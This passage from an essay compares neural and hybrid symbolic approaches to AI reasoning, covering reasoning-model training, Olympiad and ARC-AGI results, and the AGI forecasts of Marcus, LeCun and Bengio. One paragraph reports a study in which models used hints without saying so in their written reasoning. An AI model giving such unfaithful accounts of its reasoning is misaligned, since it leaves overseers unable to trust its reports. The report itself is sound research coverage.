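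2. An ordinary program checks each solution, either by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the model's code on test cases. In the simplest version, a correct solution scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.
3. The program compares each score *r* with the group's average *m*, using the formula A = (r − m) / s, where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores.
4. Gradient descent makes the tokens in solutions with a positive *A* more likely and the tokens in the others less likely.

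Suppose 2 of 8 solutions are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so *A* is 1.73 for each correct solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

Nobody grades the individual steps. DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero in this way, starting from an ordinary language model, without examples of good reasoning. Its accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its own work. DeepSeek also tried a tree search like AlphaZero's, but could not get it to work well enough.

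When R1 answers a question, it is therefore a transformer generating text, with no symbolic engine attached. A symbolic program checked its answers during training, but R1 runs without it, much as the chess transformer could play without Stockfish. This training method works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and is much harder to apply to an essay or a business plan.

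### Is this Bengio's System 2?

Reasoning models fit Bengio's description of System 2 in that they are slow, work in words, and do best on problems where a quick guess fails. The same network makes the quick guesses and does the slow reasoning, which is what Bengio wanted instead of a separate reasoning program.

They even have something like the small "thought" in his consciousness prior. Inside the network, thousands of numbers represent each token. But when the model chooses its next token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the choice carries at most about 17 bits of information, since 2¹⁷ is 131,072. Anything it wants to carry forward as text has to fit through this narrow channel. Bengio had proposed designing such a bottleneck, whereas language models got one from the form of written language. (The comparison isn't exact, because a transformer can also look back at the numbers it calculated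 for earlier tokens.)

Today's models still lack some of what he wanted. The driver in his example practises a new traffic rule until it becomes a habit, but a model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so repeated use of a rule does not make it automatic. The written steps are also an unreliable guide to how the model got its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions that contained a hint to the answer. When the models used the hint, their written steps mentioned this only 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for R1. People also give mistaken accounts of their own thinking, but these results make it risky to treat the written steps as a record of deliberate reasoning.

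Reasoning models seem to behave much as Bengio described, though the mechanism he described fits them poorly. The biggest change was in their training, which rewarded them for answering difficult questions correctly.

### Two routes to an Olympiad medal

Mathematics allows a fairly direct comparison of hybrids with networks that reason in ordinary language, because both have attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this annual competition, school students get two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each.

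DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, announced in January 2024, was a classic hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic system. Its symbolic engine applied fixed rules of geometry to the facts about a diagram and derived everything that followed. Many proofs also need a new point or line that is not in the original problem. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, for example, it helps to mark the midpoint of the third side. A neural language model generated such additions, and the engine then ran again.

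AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad geometry problems. Its symbolic engine solved 14 without the language model, and 18 when its designers added hand-written rules for what to add to the diagrams. This is good evidence for Marcus's view that neural and symbolic methods complement each other. The language model was also trained on 100 million examples that the engine produced from random diagrams.

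AlphaProof, which followed in July 2024, wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that accepts a proof only if every step follows from what came before. A network proposed steps, a tree search explored them, and each proof that Lean accepted became training material. AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry together solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

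The hybrids had help that human contestants do not get. Experts translated the problems into formal languages, as Google DeepMind (2025) later explained, and the computation took two to three days. A year later, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think read the questions and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, solving five of the six problems within the time limit and scoring 35 points. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI had announced the same score for a model of its own, and that only 67 of the 630 human contestants won gold.

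| System | Year | Result | What was symbolic while it solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 2024 | 25 of 30 past geometry problems | Deduction engine |
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | 28 of 42 points | Lean, tree search and deduction engine |
| Gemini Deep Think | 2025 | 35 of 42 points | Nothing that Google disclosed |
| OpenAI's model | 2025 | 35 of 42 points | Nothing, by OpenAI's account |

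According to The Decoder, OpenAI's model had no code or external tools, and three former Olympiad gold medallists reviewed its proofs. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded Google's proofs. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the organisers offered the company a version of the contest in Lean, but it declined because it was working on general reasoning in natural language.

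These results are strong evidence that a network can do difficult mathematics without help from a symbolic engine. Symbolic programs may still have played a part in its training, which neither company described fully. Harmonic, a company that builds mathematical AI, reported that its system Aristotle had also solved five of the six problems from 2025 by the formal route, with proofs that Lean had checked.

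By 2026 the companies were aiming at research problems. OpenAI stated in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for decades. The conjecture is that any network of points and lines that stays connected when any one line is removed has a set of closed loops that covers every line exactly twice. Olympiad graders already know how to solve the problems they mark, but an open question has no model answer, and an error in a long proof can be hard to find. Lean, a proof checker, may therefore remain useful for checking proofs even if networks no longer need it to find them. Using it this way would not show that networks cannot reason without it, since mathematicians also use it to check proofs.

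### Are models that run code hybrids?

In July 2025, shortly before the Olympiad results, Marcus (2025) argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had adopted his hybrid approach without admitting it. Their models could write a Python program and have an interpreter run it. Marcus counted this combination as a hybrid because an interpreter is entirely symbolic, and he quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who agreed.

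His evidence was that models did better with such tools. In his informal tests, ChatGPT produced a crossword containing the word "RCRCT", while o3 wrote a program and built a valid grid. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 impressed him most. It showed much higher scores on a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam when the model had tools. But Grok's tools included web search as well as code, so part of the improvement may have come from looking things up.

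*"La gran mentira" de la IA* (2026), an opinion column in Infobae, recounts a cleaner comparison from OpenAI in August 2024. OpenAI wanted its model to give answers in an exact format, like a form with fixed fields. Training alone achieved this in 93 per cent of test cases, and adding a program that blocked every token that would break the format raised the figure to 100 per cent. This clearly shows what a symbolic rule can add, though filling in a form correctly takes only modest intelligence.

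The strongest reply to Marcus is that the network learned to use these symbols. For the crossword, o3 had to recognise that code would help, write the program itself and interpret the result. Marcus wrote that the companies were building in this capacity "rather than learning it", which seems only half right. The companies built the interpreter and connected the model to it, but OpenAI and xAI both said they had trained their models by reinforcement learning to use the tools. Learning to use an external tool does not make that tool part of a model's innate structure.

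Reinforcement learning also gets around LeCun's objection to combining logic with neural networks. Scientific American reports that he called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way networks learn. With reinforcement learning, gradients do not have to pass through the logic, so the interpreter can be a black box. Training requires only how each weight affects the probability of the tokens the model wrote, and whether the final answer was right.

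The reply is a stronger argument against the claim that AI needs innate machinery than against the claim that it needs symbols. A Python program for copying digits works on every number, including 1111. The interpreter guarantees this, and the network that wrote the program may still be unable to copy every number reliably by itself. Marcus had also never insisted that people write the rules by hand. His better objection is that the network can write the wrong program, and is more likely to when a problem looks unlike its training examples.

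In 2026 Marcus extended the argument to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. On 31 March Anthropic accidentally published its source code, more than 500,000 lines that surround the language model. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to one section of 3,167 lines with 486 branching points, most of them rules of the form "if this, then that". He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because its models were larger.

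The code does not support such a strong claim. Nearly all software, including web browsers, contains rules of this kind, and a program that asks for permission before deleting a file is not reasoning. Finding out what made Claude Code good would require running the same model without the surrounding code, and a weaker model with it.

Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, describes a study in which Timothy Duggan and three colleagues at Tufts University had robots solve the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. A hybrid system with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts with three blocks and 78 per cent with four, a version it had not seen in training. The better of two purely neural systems succeeded in 34 per cent of attempts with three blocks, and neither ever succeeded with four. The hybrid clearly did better, but Marcus acknowledges that its designers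 built it for this task. He wants a general system that can work out what each new situation requires.

### Chollet's test and the knowledge it assumes

Chollet had proposed a test for this ability in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a paper from November 2019, the month before the Montreal debate. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a designer can get as much skill as desired by building in knowledge or supplying more practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. Leaving out some details, his formula averages the following quantity over many tasks:

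GD / (P + E)

*GD* is how much the task differs from what the system has encountered before, *P* is how much its prior knowledge helps with the task, and *E* is how much its experience helps. A system is more intelligent if it needs less prior knowledge or experience to master an unfamiliar task. *P* and *E* are close to the innate knowledge and experience in Marcus's formula, but Chollet wanted to measure them, at least in principle.

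He thought that a fair comparison between people and machines requires both to start with similar knowledge. He therefore designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, that assumes only what Spelke's research suggests people have from the start or acquire very early:

- **Objects:** things hold together, continue to exist, and affect each other by contact.
- **Goals:** some things act with a purpose, and usually do so efficiently.
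- **Numbers:** one can count, compare, and add or subtract small amounts.
- **Geometry:** shapes can be rotated, reflected or enlarged, and things can be inside or outside one another.

Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to slide each shape until it touches a wall. Every task has its own rule, so memorizing the answers to old tasks should not help.

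The list overlaps heavily with the one Marcus presented at NYU, but Chollet's purpose was to describe the knowledge the test assumes. A designer can program this knowledge into a machine or let the machine learn it.

Both methods have had some success. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won the first public contest in 2020, with about 21 per cent. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, scored about 5 per cent in 2024. Then reasoning models arrived, and in December of that year ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gave o3 75.7 per cent. (ARC Prize is the foundation that now runs Chollet's tests.)

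Solvers that use programmed knowledge remain very cheap to run. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver that Case and Danger built in 2026 without a neural network. It searches for short programs that explain the examples, guided by built-in detectors for things such as objects. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Together with a neural solver, it reached 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard. But by November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, and large networks had learned far more of what the test requires than anyone had programmed by hand.

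### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the fixed puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to work out the controls and the goal without instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is the ratio of the human player's number of actions to the machine's, squared, with a maximum of 1. A machine that solves a level in 20 actions when the person took 10 therefore scores 25 per cent. The best model at launch scored below 1 per cent.

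In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the program that connects a model to the test. It sends the model each new grid, passes the model's moves back to the game, and determines how much the model can remember.

The Standard harness treats every company's model alike. It gives the model all the information needed to solve the game, but the model has to decide what to keep as notes. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model use memory features that its company designed. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses a long history into a summary.

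OpenAI had argued for these features in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It objected that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considered general settings fair if they were available to every customer, but ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge about the test.

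This distinction matters for interpreting Astra's 37-point gap. The adapter gave Astra a better memory, but not the rules of any game, a notion of objects or a program for planning. The gap therefore shows that an able system can fail for lack of a better memory. The exact cause is less clear. ARC Prize did not test the two memory features separately, and Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning set to "none", when there should have been little hidden reasoning to preserve.

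The gap isn't a measure of progress, because both scores belong to the same model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, since Sol had used the standard harness. Progress there was rapid too. Infobae gives these figures for two later models, and puts the best Standard score in November at 81.2 per cent:

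| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 63.9% | 99.1% |

Scores in the minimal harness rose from under 1 per cent to 81.2 per cent in eight months. That improvement must have come mostly from the models, which counts against Marcus's suggestion that the code around the models now matters more than the models do.

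Other harnesses contribute reasoning of their own. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built one that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test it against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. They reported 95.35 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. ARC Prize has not verified this score, and the researchers reran low-scoring games at a stronger setting and kept the better result. Still, it is far above the 38.3 per cent that Sol reached with improved memory alone, which suggests that writing explicit rules helped a great deal, as Marcus would expect.

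Two months later Astra was doing something similar without such a harness. In the Standard harness, it wrote its notes in a compact notation it had made up for the game. One plan was to extend mechanism 8 to length 3, retract mechanism 10 to length 2, then shorten mechanism 8 to length 1. By Marcus's definition this is symbol manipulation, since "extend" is an operation that applies to any mechanism and any length. The notes also seem to have mattered, because they were the model's main way of carrying its conclusions forward.

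Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", but added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was. He has a good case that symbols are valuable. But nobody at OpenAI is known to have programmed the notation, so it is evidence that symbols don't need to be built in.

As far as anyone outside the companies knows, designers did not program Chollet's priors, such as objects and counting, into these models either. The models learned enough about them to play games that assume such knowledge, although the games are much simpler than the videos that V-JEPA failed on. The model receives the grid as text, with each cell already labelled, so it does not have to find objects in a picture of a cluttered room.

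It is uncertain how far the skill extends, because companies could train their newer models on similar games once ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. On one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. ARC Prize also noted that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, and it did not claim that Astra had general intelligence.

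### Three meanings of "hybrid"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "hybrid", which has at least three meanings.

| Meaning | Examples | Whom it would vindicate |
|---|---|---|
| Designers join a network to a symbolic engine suited to the task | AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof, the Tufts robot | Marcus, on both symbols and built-in structure |
| A network learns to write programs that a general interpreter runs | o3 with Python, Astra with coding tools | Marcus on symbols, LeCun on learning |
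| A network learns to manipulate symbols without an outside engine | The 2025 Olympiad models, Astra's notes | Bengio |

In 2024, task-specific engines looked like the best way to solve Olympiad mathematics problems, but a year later general models scored higher without them. These engines still have advantages where data is scarce or energy use matters. The Tufts robot, for example, used almost a hundred times less energy than the neural systems it was compared with.

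Models that write and run programs are now common, and they partly support both NYU debaters. The interpreter that runs the programs does exactly what Marcus said networks could not do reliably. But the network learned when to use it, and Python contains no knowledge of objects, places or causes, so it is nothing like the innate machinery Marcus listed. Sutton told Nature, in an interview that Scientific American carried, that adding a "more manually crafted" symbolic element was probably a mistake. That description hardly fits a general interpreter, since the model writes the programs itself.

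A network that handles symbols on its own is closest to what Bengio predicted, though the Olympiad models used a simpler method than his. It would also be a hybrid under Marcus's definition in Noema, if the network really uses symbols, so his claim that AI needs hybrids is as hard to refute as his claim about symbols. The evidence since 2025 has weakened the narrower claim that designers have to supply the symbolic part.

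Designers may still want to supply some of it for another reason. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July 2026 that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model, according to Infobae. Apart from the visual interface, most of what remains deals with security, permissions and automatic checks. Infobae's columnist gives the example of a company that never wants its assistant to refund more than $500. A model may ignore an instruction not to exceed that amount, but it cannot get past a limit in the program that makes the payment.

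## How far each side thought general intelligence was, and how that has aged

During the debates, Marcus, LeCun and Bengio all thought general intelligence was a long way off. Of the three, Marcus, the critic of deep learning, gave the earliest dates for its arrival.

### What LeCun and Marcus agreed on before they started

Marcus opened the NYU debate with a list of points on which he and LeCun agreed. Marcus, in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, recalls that he sent LeCun the list earlier that day and that LeCun quickly confirmed it. The points were roughly these:

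- AI was still in its infancy.
- A machine with human-level intelligence would have to learn, and deep learning was a powerful way to make it learn.
- Deep learning was not enough by itself.
- Learning from rewards without a model of the world was not enough either.
- AI systems needed better internal models for predicting what would happen next.
- Nobody had solved common-sense reasoning.

LeCun had therefore accepted much of Marcus's account of the problems before the debate began, and they spent the evening discussing how to solve them. Bengio took a similar view. In a 2018 interview that Marcus quoted in Nautilus, Bengio said he wanted to extend deep learning to reasoning, understanding causes and exploring the world, and he warned researchers not to be satisfied with "short-term, incremental advances".

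### The dates they gave

The futurist Martin Ford (2018) interviewed all three men for *Architects of Intelligence* between February and August 2018 and asked each how far away human-level AI was.

LeCun thought the main obstacle was that machines could not learn how the world works by watching it, as babies and animals do. He guessed that a breakthrough might come in two years and need another ten to work properly, or might take 10 or 20 years. He said there were more obstacles after this one and nobody knew how many, so general intelligence might take 50 years, or 100.

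Bengio called it useless to guess a year for human-level AI, although he was sure it would not arrive "in the next few years". He explained the uncertainty with LeCun's comparison, saying that researchers were near the top of one hill and could now see others, but could not count them. He said the missing pieces included an understanding of causes, learning without labels, and the ability to connect language to real things.

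Marcus thought general intelligence might come in 2030 "if we're phenomenally lucky", more likely in 2050, and in 2130 at worst. He thought machines still needed common sense and a way to combine symbolic knowledge with perception, but the number of people and the amount of money in the field made him hopeful.

Marcus's most likely date for general intelligence was 32 years away, while LeCun was thinking of 50 to 100 years. Marcus may have expected it sooner because he thought some of the missing tools already existed in symbolic AI, whereas LeCun was waiting for a method that nobody had invented. But LeCun's figures were loose. *Artificial general intelligence is a Rorschach Test* describes a panel from LeCun's years at Facebook where he said he hated the phrase "AGI", because human intelligence is itself specialized, but hoped to see machines reach the human level in "a few decades".

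Ford also asked his 23 interviewees for the year by which human-level AI would be at least 50 per cent likely. Five declined, and most of the others answered anonymously, so the results do not show which guesses, if any, came from the three debaters. The 18 guesses ran from 2029, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, to 2200, by Rodney Brooks, so none of the dates has passed yet. Their mean was 2099 and their median 2093, much later than the 2040 to 2050 that most other surveys gave.

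### Claims that events can test

The three rarely made forecasts when they discussed the limits of deep learning. Marcus's case for supplementing deep learning, for example, implied nothing about how much it could do by itself. But he sometimes suggested that trouble was close. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) reported his warning that inflated expectations could bring another "AI winter", a period when interest and funding collapse.

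A year later, in Synced's *AI Hasn't Found Its Isaac Newton* (2019), he said he expected no huge advances in 2019. He also worried that funders might give up on AI if driverless cars were still only at the demonstration stage in 2025. Synced published the interview on 15 February 2019, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

LeCun also told Ford that AI would not make significant progress until machines could learn by observation, which was a stronger claim than his argument needed.

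The table covers the claims that are definite enough to check.

| Claim | Date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: no significant progress until machines learn by observation, without labels | 2018 | Learning without labels produced large language models, but from text | Right about the method, wrong about needing to watch the world |
| Bengio: no human-level AI in the next few years | 2018 | None arrived | Right |
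| Bengio: a computer that only reads will find it hard to get the meaning of words | 2018 | Models trained mainly on text use and explain most words correctly | Mostly wrong in practice |
| Bengio: common sense will emerge from learning | 2018 | Models learned a great deal of it from text, but much less from video | Partly right |
| Marcus: deep learning has no obvious way to take in facts such as "dogs have noses" and build on them | 2018 | Language models do both, with some mistakes | Wrong |
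| Marcus: he will eat his hat if a deep network invents mathematics and astronomy | 2018 | OpenAI says a model has solved an open problem in mathematics, but no network has invented a science | His hat is safe so far |
| Marcus: a driverless taxi that can go anywhere is at least a decade away | 2018 | By 2025 Waymo was carrying passengers without drivers, within parts of a few cities | Right so far |
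| Marcus: systems that do not reason over detailed internal models of the world will "forever resemble GPT-2" | 2020 | Later models stopped making GPT-2's simple mistakes but are still not fully reliable | Mostly wrong |
| LeCun: within five years, nobody sensible will use models that generate text one token at a time | 2023 | Nearly all leading language models still worked this way in 2026 | Looks wrong, with until 2028 to run |

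Marcus's most accurate predictions were about driverless cars. He told Ford that a service in Phoenix might come very soon, because the weather is good and the streets are quiet, but that Manhattan would be much harder. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. His worry about funding did not come true. By 2025 the cars were more than demonstrations, and investment in AI was higher than ever.

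LeCun has been less accurate about particular technologies than about methods. He claimed that language models would never learn from text that a book moves when the table under it moves, and was proved wrong within a year. He also guessed that convolution might be obsolete by 2028, which looks doubtful.

### The laundry and the frogs

Marcus published the exact wording of his GPT-2 examples, which makes them unusually useful. In one, someone dropped clothes off at the dry cleaner's the day before and has not picked them up. Asked where the clothes are, GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house". In another, it counted seventeen frogs on the log instead of seven. Marcus pointed out that GPT-2 gave the right kind of answer both times, a place and a number, but did not keep track of the situation. It did even worse on a prompt about a broken bottle full of toy soldiers, writing that the soldiers would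 "probably follow you in there".

He thought that answering such questions requires an internal model of the situation and a way to update the model when something changes. He expected more data to help a little but not to solve the problem. He suspected that adding images would not be enough either, since blind children develop rich models of the world without them.

OpenAI released GPT-3 four months after he published this argument. It had more than a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2 but much the same design, so it was a good test of whether size alone would help. In August 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published an article about it in MIT Technology Review. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their questions. GPT-3 did not answer the laundry question and instead wrote that the speaker had a lot of clothes. Given a story in which someone put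 a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drank it, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker was dead. Marcus and Davis also released the full set of their trials, which had about as many successes as failures.

Part of the dispute that followed was about how to prompt GPT-3. It was trained to continue text, so it may continue a silly story in a silly way. The writer Gwern Branwen, who tested GPT-3 extensively, argued that a good answer shows that a model has certain knowledge, but a bad answer does not show that the knowledge is missing, because a better prompt might bring it out. This is a fair point about knowledge, but Marcus was mainly concerned with reliability, and people who rely on a model need it to answer correctly even when the question is badly worded.

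In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried such questions on a newer version of GPT-3, which correctly answered several that earlier models had got wrong. He predicted that larger models would get the rest right. Marcus replied that correct answers to published examples proved little, since OpenAI could have trained the model on them, and that new examples would expose the same weakness.

Marcus was right that a famous question makes a poor test. But models also learned to answer new questions of the same kind. People asked them every day about situations nobody had described before, and the models are unlikely to have memorized all the answers. By 2026 critics usually needed much longer or stranger problems to find mistakes.

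### Did language models acquire models of the world?

Marcus claimed that systems will resemble GPT-2 only if they "do not represent and reason over" structured internal models, so he could answer that later systems improved because they acquired such models. Researchers have looked for these models in small networks, where they can check the results.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network was given only the names of the squares, without a picture of the board or the rules, and learned to predict legal moves. The researchers could work out from its internal numbers whether each square was empty or which player held it. When they altered those numbers as if a piece had changed colour, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board, showing that it had learned a model of the board and was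 using it to make predictions.

A 2024 experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues was less encouraging. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in New York, and the best ones gave valid directions nearly every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained streets that do not exist and could not be built. When 1 per cent of the streets were closed, forcing detours, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent.

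Both results seem relevant to large language models, although neither study tested one on everyday situations. A network can learn a model of the world from sequences alone, which Marcus doubted in 2020. That model can be good enough for ordinary questions but still contain errors that appear only when something unusual happens. If large models are like this, Marcus was right that they would fail when circumstances changed, but not that they would keep failing at simple questions.

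### Why Bengio came to expect it sooner

Bengio changed his view of timing more than the other two. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He explained in April that he probably would not have signed a year earlier, but that progress had been faster than he expected and machines could now converse well enough to pass for people.

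Before this, he had thought that human-level AI would take several decades or even a century. During 2023 he began to speak of roughly 5 to 20 years. He still considered the models weak at System 2 reasoning, but no longer assumed this would take decades to fix. He also worried that digital minds would have advantages over people, since many copies of a program can each learn something different and then share it.

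Marcus signed the same letter for different reasons. He wanted to keep companies from spreading unreliable systems that people would trust, and he did not think general intelligence was close. LeCun opposed the pause. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, said he and LeCun were concerned about the proposal. So a person's view of the letter was a poor guide to when they expected general intelligence.

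In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build an AI that explains and predicts events without having goals of its own. On 6 November that year he and LeCun took part in a Financial Times panel in London (transcript published by The Singju Post). Bengio said that the length of the tasks AI could plan had been growing exponentially for about six years, and that if this continued, AI would match an employee at some engineering work in about five more years. He warned that the trend might not continue and that people should not make confident claims either way. LeCun expected machines to overtake people at different tasks at different times rather than all at once, and he still thought that researchers needed new ideas.

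Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes with the support of about 30 countries. In the second edition, from February 2026, he and his colleagues considered it plausible that progress before 2030 would slow down, continue at the same pace or speed up dramatically. This is close to his position in 2018, when he refused to name a year, except that he then ruled out human-level AI in the next few years and no longer does.

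In early 2026 he also said that he had become much more optimistic about finding a way to make AI safe. He had not returned to his earlier view that there were decades in which to find it.

### LeCun leaves Meta

LeCun grew more critical of language models as they improved, and in June 2022 he published a plan for a different kind of machine. ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun* explained that this plan implied most of the big projects in AI would never reach human-level intelligence. His main complaint was that language models have no model of the world for testing actions before taking them. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* describes a 2024 lecture in which he said that they can pass the bar exam but cannot do simple practical tasks, and that many animals plan better than they do.

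He also had a mathematical argument, which he presented at an NYU conference in March 2023. It works in the same way as the random slips that can spoil a long Tower of Hanoi solution. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If *e* is 1 per cent and the answer is 1,000 tokens long, *P* is about 1 in 23,000. LeCun concluded that models of this type were doomed unless researchers redesigned them, and predicted that they would fall out of use within five years.

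The formula assumes that every error is fatal and that errors are independent, but neither has to be true. Reasoning models often detect a mistake and try again. If a model repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the effective value of *e* falls to 0.01 per cent and *P* rises to about 90 per cent. The argument was more persuasive for the models of early 2023, which seldom corrected their own mistakes.

In November 2025 LeCun announced that he would leave Meta, formerly Facebook, after 12 years. Earlier that year Meta had reorganised its AI work around a new group focused on large language models. LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, is based in Paris and raised about $1 billion in March 2026. He wants it to build systems that understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan. LeCun and Manyika discuss one scientific use for such systems. If a network can predict how a change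 would affect a chemical compound, a program can search for changes that would give the compound a property chemists want. LeCun thought the same method could help doctors choose treatments and robots choose actions.

His estimates also became shorter, though this can be easy to miss given his criticism of language models. In October 2024 he said that getting his proposed design to work would take years, "if not a decade", compared with the 50 or 100 years he had mentioned to Ford. In April 2026, Brown University (2026) reported that he still thought machines that rival people were a long way off, though he expected AI to be a great help in fields such as materials science well before then.

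### Marcus's wagers

Marcus has tried to make his doubts precise by offering bets. In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if general intelligence had not arrived by 2029. Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet that it would not, and he and Davis proposed five tests:

- watch a film and explain what is going on, including the characters' motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
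- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus would lose if machines passed at least three by the end of 2029. Musk did not take the bet. In December 2024 Marcus agreed to a similar bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. It covers ten tasks, from understanding a new film to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to charity, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000. Marcus got 10-to-1 odds because Brundage was betting on very ambitious progress, so a win for Marcus would not show that he is generally right about AI.

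By late 2026, the tasks involving code and proofs looked much closer to being achieved than they had in 2022, but cooking in a stranger's kitchen was still well beyond any robot that companies had shown publicly.

Marcus's other forecasts have often been too pessimistic. He published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Hoffmann's interview *Not on the Best Path*, from around the time of Marcus's 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*, reports his view that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". He may have been right about simply training larger models on more text, but companies then made rapid progress by training models to reason, which is still deep learning.

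He has been more successful at predicting that general intelligence would not arrive by a given date. In December 2025 he forecast that it would not come in 2026 or 2027. In a June 2025 debate, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI*, he argued that AI had not solved basic problems he described in 2001. His opponent Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expected general intelligence by 2028.

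### What LeCun and Marcus still disagree about

In early 2023, LeCun answered questions on Twitter about the limits of language models. Marcus agreed with all of his answers and joked that LeCun had begun to "channel" him. Both men thought that larger models would not be enough, that companies were exaggerating what they had, and that machines needed a better grasp of everyday physics. They also admired Cicero, a Meta program that plans and negotiates in the board game Diplomacy.

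This was mostly a return to the list of 2017, and Marcus and LeCun still disagreed about the remedy. In the interview *AI critic Gary Marcus*, Marcus argued that LeCun was starting to accept his criticisms, but also complained that LeCun dismissed his ideas without engaging with them. LeCun had again cast doubt on symbol manipulation as a route to better AI.

They disagree about innateness too, although LeCun's plan from 2022 contains a good deal of structure. It has separate modules for perception, predicting the world, choosing actions, short-term memory and overall control. A sixth measures the machine's discomfort, and the designers fix part of this module permanently to give the machine something like built-in drives. LeCun had already told Ford that machines might need some prior structure to motivate them and make them behave properly around people.

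LeCun now accepts quite a lot of what Marcus calls *a* in his formula, the innate algorithms, but still wants the machine to learn what objects, places and causes are. Most of the ten elements that Marcus presented at NYU are of the kind LeCun wants learned. So the two can agree that a machine needs a world model but disagree about whether any of the model's contents should be innate.

### How close general intelligence looked in late 2026

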